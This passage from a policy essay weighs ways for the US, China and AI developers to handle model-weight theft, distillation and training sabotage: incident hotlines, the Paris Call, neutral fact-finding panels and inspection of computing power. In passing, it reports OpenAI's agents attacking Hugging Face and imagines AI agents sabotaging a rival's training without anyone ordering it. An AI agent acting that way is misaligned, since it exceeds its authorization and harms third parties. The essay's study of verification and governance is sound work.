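Past hotlines give some reason for doubt. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officials will not talk until their leaders have decided how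 to respond, which can take days. A delay that long is tolerable in cases of distillation, but too slow for a fast-moving attack.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the mechanism doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognize that they share vulnerabilities. This seems right, and is the main appeal of starting with notification. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that the governments will use it effectively. The plan also leaves out the companies, which would usually be the first to know about an incident.

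### What the experts proposed

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes more specific ideas that two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese security experts published shortly before the summit. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed similar red lines, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

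Jiang worries that one country's AI might automatically defend against suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake this response for an attack and retaliate. A caller on the hotline could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The third option is the most useful for AI developers, since OpenAI could not honestly have said anything more definite in the first days after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

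Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. The proposals are about war rather than theft, but their requirement of human control would also help to enforce a promise not to sabotage training. If a state had promised that people would authorize every such operation, it could not excuse sabotage by one of its AI agents by saying that nobody had ordered it.

### Shared alerts in the Paris Call

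On 9 November several governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It shares only its name and French sponsorship with the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the text and list of signatories. The signatories committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". Developers also promised to have ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use.

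The more specific language about alerts is weaker. The signatories only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents and losses of control. They will explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help, but they set no deadline for sending an alert and no penalty for failing to send one. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

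OpenAI, Hugging Face, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so the next incident between those companies may go more smoothly. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or any of the Chinese companies accused of distillation. A system of alerts among the signatories would help victims share information, as the Frontier Model Forum does, but it would not give an accused Chinese developer a way to answer.

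A shared alert about a flaw in one developer's security could help a competitor exploit the same flaw elsewhere. The parties could reduce this risk by sending reports only to a small group of security staff and withholding the technical details until the victim has repaired the flaw.

### Letting someone neutral examine the evidence

When talking fails, the parties need someone whose findings both will accept. Such findings make the second premise, that victims trace breaches to the right party, more reliable. They also make a justified penalty easier to impose, because allies and customers are more likely to support it.

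Britain and Russia once used neutral fact-finding to avoid a war over a false alarm. In October 1904 Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank, in the North Sea, and killed two fishermen. The Russians thought there were Japanese torpedo boats among them. Many people in Britain wanted war, but the two governments asked a commission of five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, to investigate. In February 1905 the commission found that no torpedo boats had been there and that nothing justified opening fire. It added that its findings did not discredit the Russian admiral's ability or humanity. Russia paid £66,000 in compensation.

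The commission had a few advantages that an AI inquiry might lack. Nobody disputed who had fired, the witnesses were available, and Britain could wait four months.

An examiner also depends on what the parties hand over. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, investigated without the plane's flight recorders, which the Soviet Union had secretly recovered. Investigators could not establish with any confidence how the crew had strayed off course until Russia released the recordings almost ten years later.

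For two American companies, the examiner could be a security company or a research organisation such as METR, which has already examined OpenAI's agents. For an American and a Chinese company, the examiner would probably have to be a panel. Each side would choose one expert, and the others would come from countries that both sides accept, such as Singapore or Switzerland. It will be difficult to find people who understand the most advanced models but have never worked for either party. A panel that includes somebody from a rival's country also needs strict rules on what its members may see and take home.

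The table shows roughly what an examiner would need in each kind of case.

| Suspected breach | From the victim | From the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Theft of weights** | Access logs, a sealed copy of the weights and a hash published before the theft | The suspect model's weights and records of how it was trained |
| **Probing** | Payment details, timing and samples of the queries | A searchable copy of its training data |
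| **Sabotage** | The damaged data or code, and earlier saved versions of the model | Server logs and records of what its AI agents did |

A suspect would not want to reveal most of this. Its training data may be worth more than the model it is accused of copying, and a rival could easily make a false accusation to get that data examined. The examiner should therefore answer one narrow question, such as whether model B derives from model A, and publish only the answer and the strength of the evidence. An accuser that was repeatedly wrong could temporarily lose the right to request examinations.

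A suspect could also refuse to cooperate. The agreement could let the examiner draw conclusions from a refusal if the accuser has already shown good evidence. Without this rule, only innocent parties would have to give up their secrets.

Speed is the remaining problem. A tribunal appointed after a theft may take months to start work. If the parties have chosen examiners and filed hashes of their weights in advance, comparing two models could take only days. The comparison would not help if nobody can find the stolen copy.

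### Inspecting computing power

The most ambitious additions put inspectors or monitoring devices in data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

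The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need its approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need no approval. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the upper limit.

To enforce this, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factories and monitor what their owners do with them. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The agreement would also ban some research, because better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous. Violators would face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary. Such disruption overlaps with mutual assured AI malfunction.

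Plan A, the pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, would also rely on inspectors in American and Chinese data centres. Under both proposals, inspectors would verify limits on development. A company could comply with those limits while stealing from its rivals, and the inspectors would see only some of the signs of theft.

| Breach | What chip monitoring might reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
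| **Theft of weights** | A stolen model running in a monitored data centre, if inspectors could compare it with registered models | The copying itself, and any copy on undeclared chips |
| **Probing** | A large training run that uses a rival's answers, if inspectors could check the data | The queries, and training runs too small to report |
| **Sabotage** | When and how a training run failed, if the logs are complete | Poisoned data, and who was responsible |

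Distillation can easily stay below the limits. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. Training a model with 30 billion weights on 16 million copied answers of 2,000 tokens each would therefore take about 6 × 10^21 operations. Anthropic reported about that many exchanges in February 2026. If the coalition counted this training separately from the model's original training, it would fall below even the lower threshold.

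Scher and colleagues would first check whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Running an existing model is normally allowed, so a thief running stolen weights would look compliant unless inspectors also checked whose model it was. This would be a fairly small addition once inspectors were on site. Developers could register a hash or fingerprint of each model, and a monitoring device could check for matches.

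These proposals could help reciprocity more by repairing the fifth premise, that the parties expect to keep dealing with each other. If both sides can see that nobody is close to superintelligence, neither has to treat the next theft as the last round of the game. When a breach requires a lot of computing power, the proposals also repair the first premise. But Gan calculates that inspectors would have to work faster as computing power grew.

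The drawbacks are much greater than for notification. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, imposing costs on industry and risking leaks of sensitive information. They also accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### When inspection gives away the secrets

Leaks of sensitive information may be the hardest of these problems to solve. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) argues that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. When no level of monitoring meets both conditions, states that would prefer an agreement keep arming. The paper finds evidence of this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

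Iraq is the clearest example. Inspectors looking for banned weapons could also learn how Saddam Hussein's security forces worked and where they were. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that American spies had worked under cover on the UN inspection teams. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspections even where it had nothing illegal to hide, and doing so made it look guilty.

This problem is acute for AI developers because inspection could make theft easier, even under an agreement meant to prevent it. An inspector who can read a training program can learn the methods that make a model good, and one who can examine its weights might copy them. A map of data centres would also be useful to a saboteur.

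Engineers have proposed ways for inspectors to check a developer's compliance without exposing its secrets. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips should regularly record a hash of the weights they are training. The developer would keep its training records, and inspectors could later have a few segments of the training rerun in a secure facility that both sides trust. If the results matched the hashes, the records would be genuine. The inspectors would learn whether the developer broke the limits without taking away the weights or data.

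Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem. Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway developed a device that measures the radiation from a sealed container and shows only a green or red light. An inspector could use it to confirm that the container holds the agreed kind of material without learning how the weapon inside is built.

For AI, a similar device could compare two sets of weights and report only whether they match. Mechanisms built into the chips could show that a training run stayed within a limit. Inspectors could also stay outside the computing hall and measure its electricity use or the data flowing between groups of chips.

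These ideas address what inspectors see, but not who builds the device. Each side would have to check that the device does not send secrets to whoever built it or report compliance when a side is cheating, and the people best able to hide such a flaw work for the states most likely to want one. The methods also cannot conceal where data centres are, although the largest ones are hard to hide anyway. Comparing weights in a sealed device has the best chance of working for the three promises because it needs one short examination rather than permanent access, but nobody has yet shown that two hostile states would accept it.

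### Whether to start with reciprocity, verification or security

People who favour reciprocity alone can argue that rivals seldom accept anything more. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory for most of the Cold War and accepted them on a large scale only in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The 2015 promise on hacking included no inspections, and the United States and China had not publicly defined an incident two months after agreeing on an AI incident channel. Reciprocity needs no new institution, and each side can start on its own. An imperfect threat may be worth having if the realistic alternative is no agreement.

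This argument is persuasive about what rivals will sign now, but it doesn't show that the resulting agreement would work. Early arms control could do without inspectors because satellites could count missile silos, but satellites can't count copies of a file.

Those who want verification first can cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An unverified promise not to steal model weights could similarly leave the honest party worse off, especially if it spent less on security because it trusted the promise. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties don't trust each other, so they want each side to be able to check compliance to its own satisfaction.

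Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a more gradual sequence to the UN Security Council in September. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), he wanted to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, then build systems for verifying commitments, and then a global alert system. Verification does seem indispensable for a pause, which a party would breach by making progress in secret. But requiring verification before any promise about theft would mean waiting for devices that do not exist while thefts continued. It would also delay notification, which needs little verification because a party that reports its own accident has few reasons to invent it.

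The case for security is that it works without trust, attribution or a credible threat, since a thief who can't get in doesn't need to be deterred. Anthropic's safeguards did far more against distillers than accusations and threats of sanctions did. A developer can also start improving its security now, without a rival's consent. If it could reliably keep out even the best state hackers, it would have little need for a rival's promise not to steal.

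No developer is known to have reached that standard, and doing so could take years. Security also cannot remove every danger from insiders or from poisoned data on the public web, and promises remain useful while some attacks still succeed. In the earlier example, a developer faced 60 attempts a year to steal its weights, and an agreement that cut the attempts to six lowered the chance of at least one theft from 70% to 11%. If better security also cut each attempt's chance of success from 2% to 0.2%, the chance of at least one theft would be just over 1%.

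Better security also makes the other additions easier to accept. A developer whose weights are well protected can admit inspectors with less fear of theft or leaks, and good access logs give a neutral examiner evidence to review. It therefore makes sense to improve security and agree on notification first, then add fact-finding and inspection as the parties find methods they trust.
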